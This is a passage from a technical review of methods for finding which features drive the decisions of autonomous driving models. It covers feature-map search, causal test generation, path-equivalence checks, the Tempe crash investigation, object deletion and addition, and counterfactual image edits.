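The map also gives a rough idea of what remains untested. Neelofar and Aleti calculated the area that possible combinations of the selected features could occupy, given the highest and lowest values in the tests. The Apollo scenarios covered 33% of that area and the lane-keeping scenarios 50%. But because the area's boundary comes from the tests, this method misses rain heavier than any test contained and any feature that was never on the list.

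### Searching for the worst case in every cell

Instance Space Analysis starts from tests already run, while DeepHyperion creates new tests as it maps the features. *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, 2024) presents an improved version, DeepHyperion-CS. People first study example inputs and agree on a few features and ways to measure them. These features become the axes of a grid, and each cell stands for one combination of values, such as four to six bends driven at a medium speed. The features can describe the road or how the system drives on it.

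The program then changes an existing test slightly, runs the system on the new test and measures how close the system came to failing. It places the test in the cell that matches the test's feature values. If that cell already holds a test, the program keeps only the one in which the system behaved worse. It prioritises changing tests that have helped it explore more of the grid.

Suppose the axes are the number of bends and the sharpness of the sharpest bend. If every cell with a very sharp bend contains a failure, whatever the number of bends, sharpness is a good candidate feature. If failures occur only where a road has both many bends and a sharp one, the tester should suspect the combination. A ranking of single features might miss such a combination, and combinations seem to be common. Neelofar and Aleti cite earlier work in which at least four parameters had to be combined to produce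 a scenario with a high probability of a crash.

The grid can exaggerate how often a feature leads to failure, because each cell shows the worst test found there. A cell marked as a failure may contain one road where the system failed and hundreds that it handled well. To find out how dangerous that combination of features usually is, a tester needs the share of failures among many tests in the cell.

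DeepAtash, which Zohdinasab also developed, searches for many different failing tests near one chosen cell. It is intended for cases where a deployed system meets combinations of features that were rare or absent during development. Simulating a full drive for every candidate takes too long, so a version called DeepAtash-LR first estimates the outcome with a surrogate model, a fast approximation learned from earlier runs. Zohdinasab reports that further training on the resulting tests improved the driving system on the targeted combinations without making it worse elsewhere.

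Both programs need people to choose the features, which is a serious drawback when searching for features that nobody has thought of. DeepTheia instead takes the axes of its maps from what a neural network has learned about the kind of image in question. It alters the images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Its maps separated failing combinations from harmless ones well, and people found that images in the same cell had something in common. But Zohdinasab evaluated DeepTheia on handwritten digits and ordinary photographs, not on driving. A driving version would also have to produce scenes that change realistically as the car moves.

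Engineers still have to be able to understand a feature map. Zohdinasab used two classification tasks to compare feature maps with methods that mark parts of the input, as heatmaps do. The two approaches explained the same failures differently, which suggests that engineers could learn from using both. Across 48 questionnaires, however, software experts found none of the explanations useful in 28% of cases.

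### Choosing the next test with a causal model

Confounding can mislead testers in simulated tests as well as in driving logs. For example, if fast roads also have awkward junctions, a system may seem to stray from its lane because of its speed even if the junctions are the cause. *Causality-driven Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Guerriero and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that testers should learn causes instead of correlations from past tests. Its program, CART, represents the causes as a graph with arrows from inputs to outcomes. CART adjusts for recorded confounders such as road type, as Guo and colleagues do.

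Giamattei and colleagues tested Pylot in the CARLA simulator. They described each scenario by 16 inputs, such as road type, weather, target speed and the presence of a two-wheeler ahead. There were six safety requirements: stay near the centre of the lane, keep clear of vehicles, of pedestrians and of static objects, obey the traffic rules, and reach the destination in time. CART repeats the following steps until time runs out:

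1. Learn a causal graph from all the tests run so far.
2. Take one of the tests that came closest to a violation and choose an input to change. Half the time, choose the input with arrows to the most requirements; otherwise, choose at random.
3. Estimate from the graph what would happen for each possible value of that input.
4. Run only the most promising version in the simulator, and add the result to the collection.

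Generating a test this way took about 7 seconds, but running one took about 9 minutes. A two-hour session left time to run only about a dozen tests, so the choice of each one mattered.

The estimates were fairly accurate. After learning from 50 random tests, the causal model predicted how close another 50 tests would come to a violation, and its error was 5–6%, compared with about 15% for SAMOTA, an established program that uses surrogate models. However, SAMOTA was slightly better at ranking the tests by danger, which may be all a tester needs.

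Giamattei and colleagues then ran each program 20 times for two hours. The goal was to violate as many different requirements as possible in one set of runs and to produce as many violations as possible in another.

| Program | Tests to start from | Requirements violated, median of 6 | Violations per session, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 100 | 3 | 13.65 |
| CART | 39 | 2 | 10.95 |
| SAMOTA | 100 | 2 | 8.80 |
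| SAMOTA | 39 | 2 | 9.45 |
| Random choice | none | 2 | 5.25 |

CART with 100 starting tests produced significantly more violations than any version of SAMOTA. With 39 starting tests, its lead over SAMOTA could have been due to chance. Its advantage in the number of different requirements violated also depended on having 100 starting tests, and even then its lead over SAMOTA with 100 starting tests narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

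Nearly all of CART's 13.65 violations involved getting too close to another vehicle or failing to reach the destination in time. None of the programs produced a violation involving a pedestrian. A search that ranks features by the failures they lead to can rank only those behind failures it has produced, so these tests don't show which features affect Pylot's behaviour around pedestrians.

Giamattei and colleagues show an example of ten tests in which Pylot came too close to another vehicle, nine of which included at least one bicycle or motorcycle. They suggest that Pylot's obstacle detector may be poor at recognising two-wheelers. This explanation is reasonable, but the nine tests are weaker evidence than they look, because CART builds new tests by changing earlier ones that came close to failing. A two-wheeler in one dangerous test can therefore reappear in later ones whether or not it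 contributed to the danger. The same example also includes a harmless test with a two-wheeler and a violation without one. Rerunning the nine tests without the two-wheelers would test the explanation more directly.

The causal graph can be wrong, because an unlisted common cause of two recorded variables can produce a false arrow between them. A causal model also helps less when testers draw speed and road type independently at random, because road type then cannot confound the effect of speed, and a simple comparison gives the right answer on average. Adjusting for confounders matters more with recorded drives, or with tests left over from an earlier search, where fast roads and awkward junctions may occur together.

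### Hard roads and unsafe outcomes

Even a correct causal graph may describe the road more than the driving system. Giamattei and colleagues report that when Pylot was driving too fast in the rain, it had difficulty avoiding a vehicle that slowed down ahead. Any driver would, because tyres grip less well on wet roads. Rain does cause collisions in these tests, but this doesn't show that the software responds to rain wrongly, or at all.

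Running a second driving system on the same scenarios can help show whether a feature makes driving harder in general or the first system handles it badly. If rain raises the share of unsafe drives from 10% to 30% for the first system and from 10% to 29% for the second, rain probably makes driving harder for both. If two-wheelers raise the share from 10% to 30% for the first system but only to 11% for the second, the first system probably handles them badly. The comparison can fail when both systems learned from the same recordings, since they may share a fault.

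Whether a drive ends safely also depends on more than the car's decisions. In the rear-end collisions that Neelofar and Aleti describe, the outcome depends on the driver behind as well as on Apollo. If that driver had left more space, the same braking would have counted as safe. A car may also ignore a pedestrian completely and still pass him at a safe distance because he walks slowly. A method that checks only for crashes and near misses would count that drive as a success.

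### Obstacles that should make no difference

A tester can often tell that a change should have no effect without knowing exactly what the right decision is. Testers have applied this idea to driving networks since DeepTest (2018), which Giamattei and colleagues list among the methods that test a network on its own, outside a simulated drive. *Decictor* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2024) applies it to whole drives. The program starts from a scenario in which a person has confirmed that Apollo takes the best path, then adds vehicles or traffic cones that leave this path free. If Apollo now takes a substantially different path, Cheng and colleagues call the decision non-optimal. In one of their illustrations, the car leaves the best path when two small obstacles stand on the lane boundaries, although it could pass both with more than half a metre to spare.

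Decictor uses the recorded drive to work out which areas Apollo and the other road users occupy in each two-second interval, and keeps the new objects out of those areas. It may later remove or replace an added object, but it never changes the original ones. After each run, it discards any scenario that ended in a collision or in which Apollo failed to reach its destination, because existing crash tests can find those.

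To compare the paths, the program divides the map into squares with sides of 2 metres and lists the squares that each path crosses. It treats the two paths as equivalent if

$$\frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|} > 0.6$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the squares crossed in the original and the altered scenario. The numerator counts the squares that both paths cross, and the denominator those that at least one of them crosses. When both paths cross the same number of squares, they are equivalent if they share more than three quarters of them. The rule therefore ignores ordinary weaving within a lane, but it can also miss a short swerve around a cone. Because it looks only at position, it would miss a car that stopped for no reason and then continued along the same path.

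If the paths are equivalent, Decictor can still use the scenario as a starting point for further changes. It gives priority to scenarios in which Apollo's path, speed, acceleration or heading has already shifted, since these may be close to the point where Apollo switches to another route.

Cheng and colleagues tested Decictor on six driving tasks, including turns, a U-turn and simple lane following. They gave each search four hours and repeated it ten times. On average, Decictor found a total of 63.9 non-optimal decisions across the six tasks. A random search, which placed harmless objects without using earlier results, found 35.4. The best of seven programs designed to find safety violations found 17.2.

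Some of the 63.9 decisions are false alarms. Cheng and colleagues inspected the new paths and counted a decision as clearly non-optimal only if all of them agreed. They confirmed 38.7 decisions for Decictor and 20.9 for random placement. In lane following, they confirmed all nine decisions, and the main cause was static obstacles. In another task, they confirmed only 1.1 out of 5.8. The original path remained drivable in about 98% of cases after objects were added, but a drivable path can stop being the best choice, for example when a cautious driver would give a new vehicle more room.

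Decictor compares Apollo's behaviour before and after a change, so its results are closer to evidence about a critical feature than a list of crashes is. However, the search may have added several objects by the time Apollo changes its path, and a tester would have to remove them one at a time to learn which mattered. Apollo also received perfect information about its surroundings from the simulator instead of detecting objects with its own networks. The finding about cones therefore concerns Apollo's planning, and the tests could not have revealed an effect of glare or of a cone's colour.

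The third complication is that a simulated drive doesn't always unfold the same way, even with the same settings. Cheng and colleagues repeated their searches partly for this reason. The repeats make the average of 63.9 more reliable, but they don't show whether Apollo would avoid the same cone every time. To find out, a tester could run the altered and original scenarios 20 times each. If Apollo left the best path in 18 of the altered runs and one of the original runs, the objects almost certainly made a difference, but a result of six and four could easily be due to chance.

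### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB reported that the automated driving system was in control, the road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the woman was crossing outside a crosswalk.

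The system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, according to a summary of the investigation by the news site Smart Cities Dive, so poor visibility at night does not seem to explain the collision. The system then changed its classification of her several times and failed to predict her path. It recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid her.

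The overlooked feature was that the pedestrian was crossing where there was no crosswalk. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the NTSB's finding that the "system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The conclusion rests on a record of how the system classified her in the seconds before the crash and on this gap in the design, which helps explain those classifications.

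Fortune (2019) reports that Uber revised its software extensively and told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the woman correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is Uber's claim about its own product. Even if it is right, it doesn't isolate the effect of the missing crosswalk, because Uber changed many things at once. Testing that feature would require running the original software twice with the same woman, bicycle and speed, once on a crosswalk and once away from it.

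The crash itself is an even less direct measure of the system's decision. The safety driver was watching a video and didn't see the woman in time, and Uber had recently reduced the crew of its test vehicles from two people to one. An attentive driver might have prevented the collision, and then there might have been no federal investigation, even though the software would have had the same fault.

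A scenario test could also easily have missed the feature. The 61 features that Neelofar and Aleti used for Apollo include the number of pedestrians and the presence of a sidewalk, but not whether a pedestrian is on a crosswalk. If a system failed only with pedestrians away from crosswalks, an analysis based on that list might have identified pedestrians as a risk, but it could not have shown that crosswalks mattered. Investigators in Tempe could trace the failure to an omission in the system's design. An end-to-end model has no written rule about where pedestrians may cross, so a tester would have to think of checking crosswalks or discover their effect by altering the scene.

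## Removing, adding and altering objects in a scene

The cause of a decision is easier to isolate in a single moment than over a whole drive, and most tests on single scenes delete something. But deletion misses a cause when either of two objects would force the same decision on its own, and someone must first choose what to delete. Researchers have therefore also added objects to empty scenes and written programs to search for edits that reveal a cause.

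### Deleting road users who should not matter

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) ran an early large-scale test of this kind on motion forecasting models, which use a map and a list of surrounding road users to predict where a vehicle will go. The models predicted the path of the car that recorded the data, so the task resembled planning.

To find out which road users mattered, the researchers first had five people view each 20-second recording from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and mark every vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian that influenced the car. They asked the viewers to include doubtful cases and counted a road user as relevant if even one viewer marked it, which made it more likely that the rest were irrelevant. On average, only 13% of the road users in a scene counted as relevant.

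Roelofs and colleagues then deleted all the irrelevant road users and ran the models again. Each model proposes six paths, and its error $e$ is the average distance between the path the car actually took and the closest of the six. They measured the effect of the deletion over $n$ scenes as

$$\text{Abs}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert e_i^{\text{deleted}} - e_i^{\text{original}} \rvert$$

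The absolute value matters because deletion lowered the error in about 43% of scenes, and these decreases would otherwise offset the increases in the average. For the model MultiPath++, the average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 m, but the error in each scene changed by 0.141 m on average, or 38% of the original error. Across six versions of three models, this share ranged from 25% to 38%. The error hardly changed in most scenes, but it changed by more than a metre in a few. In one of these, the model no longer predicted the right turn that the car had made.

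These percentages don't show that the models rely on any particular parked car. Since most road users are irrelevant, deleting all the irrelevant ones often leaves an almost empty street. When the researchers deleted only as many irrelevant road users as the scene had relevant ones, the average change in error fell from 0.131 to 0.051 m. Deleting the relevant ones changed the error by 0.145 m, almost three times as much.

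Roelofs and colleagues suggest several reasons for the remaining sensitivity. The models may have memorised coincidences, such as the number of cars in a distant car park, or they may have seen too few empty streets in training. They may also use other vehicles to infer where the road runs, even though they receive a detailed map. In some scenes, the predicted paths did not follow the road layout once the vehicles were removed, which supports the last explanation. Randomly leaving out stationary road users during training reduced the average change for one model from 0.226 to 0.183 m.

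### Erasing pedestrians from photographs

Testing a model that drives from camera images instead requires a photograph without the pedestrian. Yang and colleagues produced such photographs for their study, the Check-Up. The dataset records each pedestrian's position as a three-dimensional box. Their program projects this box into the front camera image, outlines the person with a segmentation network, widens the outline by 9 pixels and fills the outlined area with plausible background. For a model that also uses LiDAR, the program deletes the laser points inside the box. Because it edits only the front camera's image, the researchers left out frames in which another camera also showed the pedestrian.

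The night-style edit darkens every pixel, weakens the colours, and adds a blue tint and some noise. It lowers the brightness of a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to about 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. A separate object detector still found the pedestrian in 89.9% of the darkened images.

The six models differ in their inputs and training. LTF and DiffusionDrive use the front camera and the ego status, and DiffusionDriveV2 adds LiDAR. All three were trained on the recordings that NAVSIM is based on. SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 are vision-language-action models, which are driving models built on a language model. SimLingo was trained to drive in the CARLA simulator, so real photographs differ from the images it learned to drive with.

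Yang and colleagues write $F$ for a model's reliance on the pedestrian and $I$ for the average distance between its plans for the original and darkened images. Over the nuScenes frames, the ratio of average $F$ to average $I$ ranged from 0.23 to 0.47 across the six models. The range rose to 0.30 to 0.64 when the researchers used only edits that the detector had verified.

The darkening therefore moved the plans two to four times as far as removing a person near the car's path did. However, the darkening changes every pixel of every image, while the removal changes a small patch of one image. This makes it a harsher control than an edit similar in size to the removal, so a ratio below 1 isn't enough to tell whether a model responds properly to pedestrians.

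### Five measurements on the same frames

Yang and colleagues measure five properties of these plans. Exposure is the planned distance divided by the distance the human driver covered, and the lighting measure is the ratio of $F$ to $I$. Specificity measures how selective the response is. Hazard sensitivity measures how much safer the plan is with the pedestrian in view, and scaling is the correlation between this gain in safety and the required braking.

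Hazard sensitivity uses only cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian comes within a metre of the path the pedestrian later took. It combines four differences, each the value for the plan with the pedestrian visible minus the value for the plan with the pedestrian removed:

$$HS = \frac{1}{4}\left[\Delta A + \Delta C + \Delta T + \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta S}{1\ \text{m}}\right)\right]$$

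$A$ is 1 if the plan avoids touching the pedestrian and 0 otherwise. $C$ is the smallest gap in metres, limited to the range 0 to 1. $T$ is the time until the gap falls below a metre, as a share of the 2.5-second plan, or 1 if that never happens. $S$ is the average gap, counting anything above 10 m as 10 m, and $\tanh$ keeps its contribution between −1 and 1.

Suppose that, without the pedestrian in view, the model plans a path that would hit him, comes within a metre of him after 1.5 seconds and keeps an average gap of 4 m. With him in view, it plans a path that misses him by half a metre, comes within a metre after 2 seconds and keeps an average gap of 4.5 m. The four terms are then 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.46, which gives a hazard sensitivity of 0.54. The six models scored between 0.00 and 0.10. The human driver's path, compared with the same plans, scored 0.57.

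| Model | Exposure | Hazard sensitivity | Scaling | Specificity | Ratio of F to I | Collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian visible | Collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 | −0.28 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.03 | −0.13 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 9.9% | 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 3.1% | 6.1% |
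| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.00 | −0.22 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 40.5% | 36.6% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 32.1% | 29.8% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 1.13 | 0.01 | −0.23 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 11.2% | 11.2% |

The human path is only a reference point, because it differs from the models' plans for many reasons besides the pedestrian. Comparing each model's collision rate with and without the pedestrian in view avoids this problem. A plan counts as a collision if it crosses the path the pedestrian later took. At 8 metres per second, having the pedestrian in view changed the rate by at most 3.9 percentage points, and the rate increased for SimLingo and AutoVLA.

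Yang and colleagues conclude that collisions depend on how far a model plans to drive rather than on what it perceives. DiffusionDrive rarely reaches a pedestrian because its plans are half as long as the human driver's, and SimLingo, which collides most, has plans more than twice as long. But AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 plan similar distances and their collision rates differ by a factor of almost three, so distance can't be the whole explanation. Removing the pedestrian has only a small effect, which suggests that perceiving the pedestrian has little to do with the collision rate.

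### Fifteen avoidances in 787 cases

The researchers also looked for individual cases of avoidance in 246 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path. The recording car was standing still in most of these scenes, so it was usually correct for a model's plan to stay the same when the pedestrian was removed. For this reason, they also ran every scene with the car's reported speed set to 4 and to 8 metres per second. Testing six models on each scene at three speeds gave 4,428 cases. In 787 of them, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of the pedestrian's position.

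A response counted as genuine avoidance if seeing the pedestrian moved the plan and widened the gap, each by an average of at least 0.5 m. Of the 787 cases, 15 (1.9%) qualified. Smaller responses were also uncommon, although some, such as slight slowing, could miss both thresholds. For every model, the median gap grew by at most 0.03 m, and the median planned distance changed by less than 0.1 m.

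Changing the reported speed creates an artificial input. AutoVLA also receives four successive frames from each camera, and these may show that the car is stationary while the ego status gives its speed as 8 metres per second. This mismatch probably doesn't explain the low rate, since the rate was also 1.9% at the recorded speed, where one of 53 cases qualified, although a rate based on a single success is very uncertain.

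The models also differed in the direction of their larger movements. At the recorded speeds, DiffusionDrive reacted in few scenes but usually moved away from the pedestrian, gaining a median of 2.16 m of distance. SimLingo moved more often than the other five models combined, towards the pedestrian in 32 cases and away in 13.

All of these tests are open-loop. On the road, a model plans again as the car approaches a pedestrian, so it might brake a moment after the plan that Yang and colleagues scored. The results show that a single 2.5-second plan hardly changed when a pedestrian was nearby, but they don't show that the car would have hit anyone. A closed-loop test of the same models could check whether it would. The researchers intend to record the same scenes with and without a pedestrian from their own vehicle, which would remove doubts about the retouched images.

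### What carried over from Boston to Singapore

Four of the seven predictions about Singapore held. Darkening again moved every plan further than removing the pedestrian did, the rankings by exposure and by specificity stayed similar, and SimLingo again collided most, with little difference between the visible and removed conditions. The specificity ranking only just passed, with a correlation of 0.60 when the required minimum was 0.60. This test included only five models, because NVIDIA replaced the sixth after the researchers had fixed their predictions, and with five models a correlation of that size can easily occur by chance.

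The prediction that hazard sensitivity would stay clearly below 0.15 failed. DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 scored 0.09 and 0.11 in Singapore, but the upper ends of their confidence intervals were 0.18 and 0.20, and the 148 frames were too few to rule out a somewhat larger response. The exact measurements also drifted too far, and a prediction about the directions in which the two edits moved the plans was the reverse of what happened.

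The researchers also tested which measurements predicted how often each model kept clear of pedestrians in the NAVSIM scenes. The NAVSIM leaderboard barely predicted this, with a rank correlation of 0.09, compared with 0.83 for specificity in Boston. The rate of pedestrian collisions in unedited nuScenes frames did almost as well, at 0.81. A tester who only needs to rank models may therefore not need to edit anything, although edits help to explain the ranking.

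### When one cause hides another

Deleting one object at a time can miss relevant objects when any one of them is enough to produce the same decision. Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, give the example of a car waiting to turn left at a T-junction while two vehicles approach. If the tester deletes either vehicle, the car still has to wait for the other. Neither deletion changes the plan, so the tester would conclude that both vehicles are irrelevant, even though they are the only reason the car is waiting.

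The researchers therefore add objects instead of removing them. They let the car plan in an empty scene, add a single object, and measure how far the plan moves on average over five seconds. At the T-junction, either vehicle alone would make the car wait, so both count as relevant under this test.

But adding objects one at a time can also miss effects that only occur when objects are combined. For example, two vans parked opposite each other on a narrow street can leave too little room to drive on, even though either van alone would leave enough. The table gives invented planned distances for both situations.

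| Objects present | T-junction, two approaching vehicles | Narrow street, two parked vans |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 m | 20 m |
| Only the first | 3 m | 20 m |
| Only the second | 3 m | 20 m |
| Both | 3 m | 5 m |

At the junction, deleting a vehicle from the full scene changes nothing, while adding one to the empty scene shortens the plan by 17 m. On the narrow street, adding a van to the empty scene changes nothing, while deleting one from the full scene lengthens the plan by 15 m. A tester who runs all four versions can calculate

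$$J = d_{12} - d_1 - d_2 + d_0$$

where $d_{12}$ is the planned distance with both objects, $d_1$ and $d_2$ the distances with one, and $d_0$ the distance with neither. $J$ is zero if each object has the same effect whether or not the other is present. It is 17 m at the junction, where each vehicle hides the other's effect, and −15 m on the street, where the vans act only together.

Each added object doubles the number of combinations to test, so ten objects have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million. In Autoware, the open-source driving software that Lusvarghi and colleagues tested, one plan takes about 160 milliseconds, so testing every combination would take under three minutes for ten objects and almost two days for twenty. Removing each object on its own from the full scene and adding each on its own to the empty scene takes only 42 plans for twenty objects, including one each for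 the full and empty scenes. This method handles both situations in the table but can still miss arrangements of three or more objects.

Lusvarghi and colleagues added objects one at a time in 10,000 simulated scenes at one junction without traffic lights. They gave each object's true position and future path directly to Autoware's planning software, so detection errors could not affect the result. In one scene, the car approached the junction at 50 km/h and a vehicle coming from the left was about to turn across its path. Adding this vehicle moved the plan by an average of 6.1 m. In a similar scene, the other vehicle stopped to give way, and adding it didn't move the plan.

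Human annotators in an earlier project would have marked the vehicle that gave way as important. Lusvarghi and colleagues see this difference as a sign that their measurement is more accurate. It is more accurate about what Autoware responds to, but annotators also judge what a driver ought to watch. If Autoware ignored a car that was about to hit it, that car would count as irrelevant under this measurement.

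They then trained a small model to estimate an object's effect from its position, speed and expected path, and from the car's own state. Each estimate takes 0.9 milliseconds, which is fast enough to map every spot around the junction where another vehicle could change the car's plan. These maps showed no effect from vehicles behind the car. A following vehicle might still matter when the car has to brake hard for something ahead, but this can't be tested in a scene with only one other vehicle. Lusvarghi and colleagues leave the influence of objects on each other to future work, and their tests included no pedestrians or cyclists.

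The empty scene can also be a problem for a learned model, which may have seen few empty streets in training. Roelofs and colleagues suspected this of their forecasting models. For a camera model, a tester would also have to erase every road user from the photograph and then paste one back in convincingly. Deletion is easier on real images, so it helps to know when masking could have distorted the result.

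Masking is unlikely to explain the 787 cases of Yang and colleagues. In each case, the plan made without the pedestrian still came within a metre of where he would be. If a red light or a second pedestrian had been enough reason to stop, the car would not have planned to drive that far. Masking could matter more in their other scenes, where the plan may stay short for several reasons at once.

### Searching for the smallest edit that flips a decision

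In *STEEX*, Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues used a program to search for the smallest realistic change to a photograph that reverses a model's decision, so the search wasn't limited to what a tester would think of deleting. They tested a classifier that judges from one image whether the car can move forward or must stop or slow down. The classifier learned from 20,000 labelled street scenes and doesn't plan a path.

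Searching over individual pixels would not work. A faint pattern of noise, invisible to people, is often enough to flip an image classifier, and nobody can learn anything about driving from it. The program therefore changes the image through a generator, a neural network that draws realistic street scenes from a list of numbers called a code. It solves

$$\min_{z}\ L_{\text{decision}}\big(M(G(z)),\,y\big) + \lambda\,L_{\text{dist}}(z, z_q)$$

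where $z_q$ is the code for the original photograph, $G(z)$ the image drawn from a new code $z$, $M$ the model under test and $y$ the opposite decision. The first term is small when the model gives the opposite decision, and the second when the new code stays close to the old one. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The search runs as follows:

1. Convert the photograph into a code from which the generator can redraw it.
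2. Calculate how a small change in each number of the code would affect the sum of the two terms.
3. Adjust all the numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the sum.
4. Repeat this 100 times, then compare the final image with the original.

STEEX divides the photograph into regions such as road, cars, trees and buildings, and keeps their outlines fixed. It can change the appearance of each kind of region but cannot move, add or remove anything. It flipped the driving model's decision in more than 99.5% of cases, mostly through changes that should affect it, such as a different traffic light colour or the brake lights of the car ahead going off.

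In one image, the edit that changed the decision to "move forward" turned the traffic light green and switched off the brake lights of the car ahead. To find out whether both changes were necessary, Jacob and colleagues repeated the search on this image but allowed changes only to the traffic light. The green light alone was enough to change the decision, which is worrying because a stopped car was blocking the way.

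They also restricted the search to buildings. Green gleams on the facades led the model to decide that it could move forward, and red gleams led it to stop. Although the researchers chose the region, the colour came from the search, and a test catalogue would probably not have included it. A plausible explanation is that the classifier responds to patches of red and green wherever they appear. A tester could check this by making the same gleam blue or putting it on a parked van.

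The search can find such features because it uses the model's sensitivity to every number in the code, including numbers whose effect on the image has no name. It doesn't need a list of candidate features. It is limited to what the generator can draw, so it can't find an effect of low sun if the generator can't draw low sun. The method also needs access to the model's internal calculations to work out how each number affects the decision.

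### Moving objects as well as repainting them

*OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removed the restriction to fixed outlines. Its generator builds a street scene from 40 "blobs", ellipses that it learned to associate with things like the car ahead or the road surface. Five numbers give each blob's position, size, shape and rotation, and a further list describes its appearance. The search can therefore move a car, repaint it, remove it or add a new one, and a tester can limit the search to any of these changes.

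OCTET also measures distance differently. It adds up the absolute changes in all the numbers, while STEEX adds up their squares. With squares, changing ten numbers by 0.1 each gives a distance of 0.1, while changing one number by 1 gives a distance of 1. With absolute values, both distances are 1, so the search is less likely to spread small changes over the whole scene. Edits are easier to interpret when only one or two objects differ.

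Zemni and colleagues tested classifiers for moving forward, stopping, and turning left or right. In one scene, the car ahead seemed to have its brake lights on, but the model didn't decide to stop. When the researchers searched only for changes to that car, they found that the model would decide to stop if the car were closer and its brake lights stood out more. When they let the search add other cars instead, a second vehicle with its brake lights on also led the model to stop. They had not expected this and suggest investigating it further.

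Redrawing the photograph can change the model's decision before the search deliberately alters anything. Zemni and colleagues report in their supplement that the decision stayed the same after redrawing in 91.3% of cases. A careful tester would discard the images for which it changed, and compare the final edit with the redrawn scene instead of the photograph. Redrawing can also lose small details.

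An edit that flips a decision is only a candidate explanation. If the original decision was marginal, a trivial change could flip it. The search finds such an edit almost every time, so finding one is not evidence of a fault, and each result applies to only one photograph. A tester would need to see the same kind of edit flip decisions in many different scenes, including scenes where the original decision was clear. Valeo (2025), the car-parts company whose laboratory developed both methods, has since presented GIFT, a framework that starts from such edited images and aims to describe a model's general behaviour in words.

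For a model that outputs a path, the search would need a different target, such as a planned distance 5 m shorter than before. This seems feasible, since Zemni and colleagues changed the target when they tested a network that marks the drivable part of the road. They drew the output they wanted and used the search to find a street that produced it. The edits showed that the network treats a lane behind a broken white line as drivable, but not one behind a double yellow line.

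### A flaw planted on purpose

Nobody knows what determines the decisions of most driving models, so it is hard to tell whether an explanation of them is correct. Zemni and colleagues therefore trained a classifier with a known flaw. It judged whether the car could turn right, but cars on the left side of the road influenced its answer, not only cars on the right. They then tested whether people could discover the flaw.

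The 40 participants were volunteers familiar with deep learning. Each looked at 16 street scenes with the model's decisions, and half the participants also saw an OCTET edit of each scene that reversed the decision. All participants then tried to predict the model's decisions for 12 new scenes without edits. The researchers chose equal numbers of correct and incorrect decisions of each kind, so that participants could not do well just by judging the road themselves.

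Those who had seen the edits predicted 70% of the decisions correctly, compared with 52.5% for the others, who did little better than guessing. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0028). When participants described the model's behavior in their own words, 65% of those who had seen the edits mentioned the left side, and none of the others did. One participant asked whether the training had included mirrored images with unchanged labels, which would be a plausible cause of such a flaw.

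The comparison between the groups is strong evidence that the edits helped, because both saw the same scenes and decisions, and nobody found the flaw from sixteen examples of ordinary behaviour alone. However, the 65% comes from counting answers that contained the word "left", and the study did not count how many participants also named features that had no effect, such as yellow lines or lane width, which several suspected. The planted flaw also concerned the position of cars, which OCTET can change easily, so the result may not carry over to a flaw involving something its generator draws badly.

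Seven of the 20 participants did not mention the left side, even though they were shown the edits. The search can add an unlisted feature to a picture, but a person still has to notice what the pictures have in common.

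## Withholding whole inputs from the model

In ablation, researchers withhold an entire input from the model and measure how its plan changes. They can use it to test inputs that don't appear in a photograph, such as the car's speed or route, and so can't be tested by retouching it. They can also withhold the camera image itself. This is cruder than erasing one pedestrian, because it removes many features at once. But ablation requires no list of objects, and it has exposed some of the best-known cases of spurious reliance in driving models.

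### Ablating a trained model or retraining it

A tester can withhold an input by setting it to zero, freezing it at an earlier value, or replacing it with a value from another drive, so that it no longer carries information about the current scene. However, setting an input to zero doesn't always blank it, because for some inputs, such as speed, zero is the normal value when the car is stationary.

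The alternative is to train a second model that never receives the input. This mostly tests what the task or benchmark requires, whereas ablating an input tests the trained model itself. Suppose a model's plans are on average 0.6 m from the human driver's path, and this error rises to 4 m when the tester freezes the camera. A second model, trained without a camera, has an error of 0.7 m. The original model therefore relies on its camera, even though a model can do almost as well on this test without one. This is possible because the second model may have learned to get from the car's speed what the first gets from the images.

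### Causal confusion

A central idea of *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) is that an extra input can make a driving model worse. The paper illustrates this with two hypothetical networks that learn to drive by imitating a person. One receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The first network can learn to brake when the light is on, because the light predicts the recorded braking very well. This fails on the road, where the light comes on only after the network has braked.

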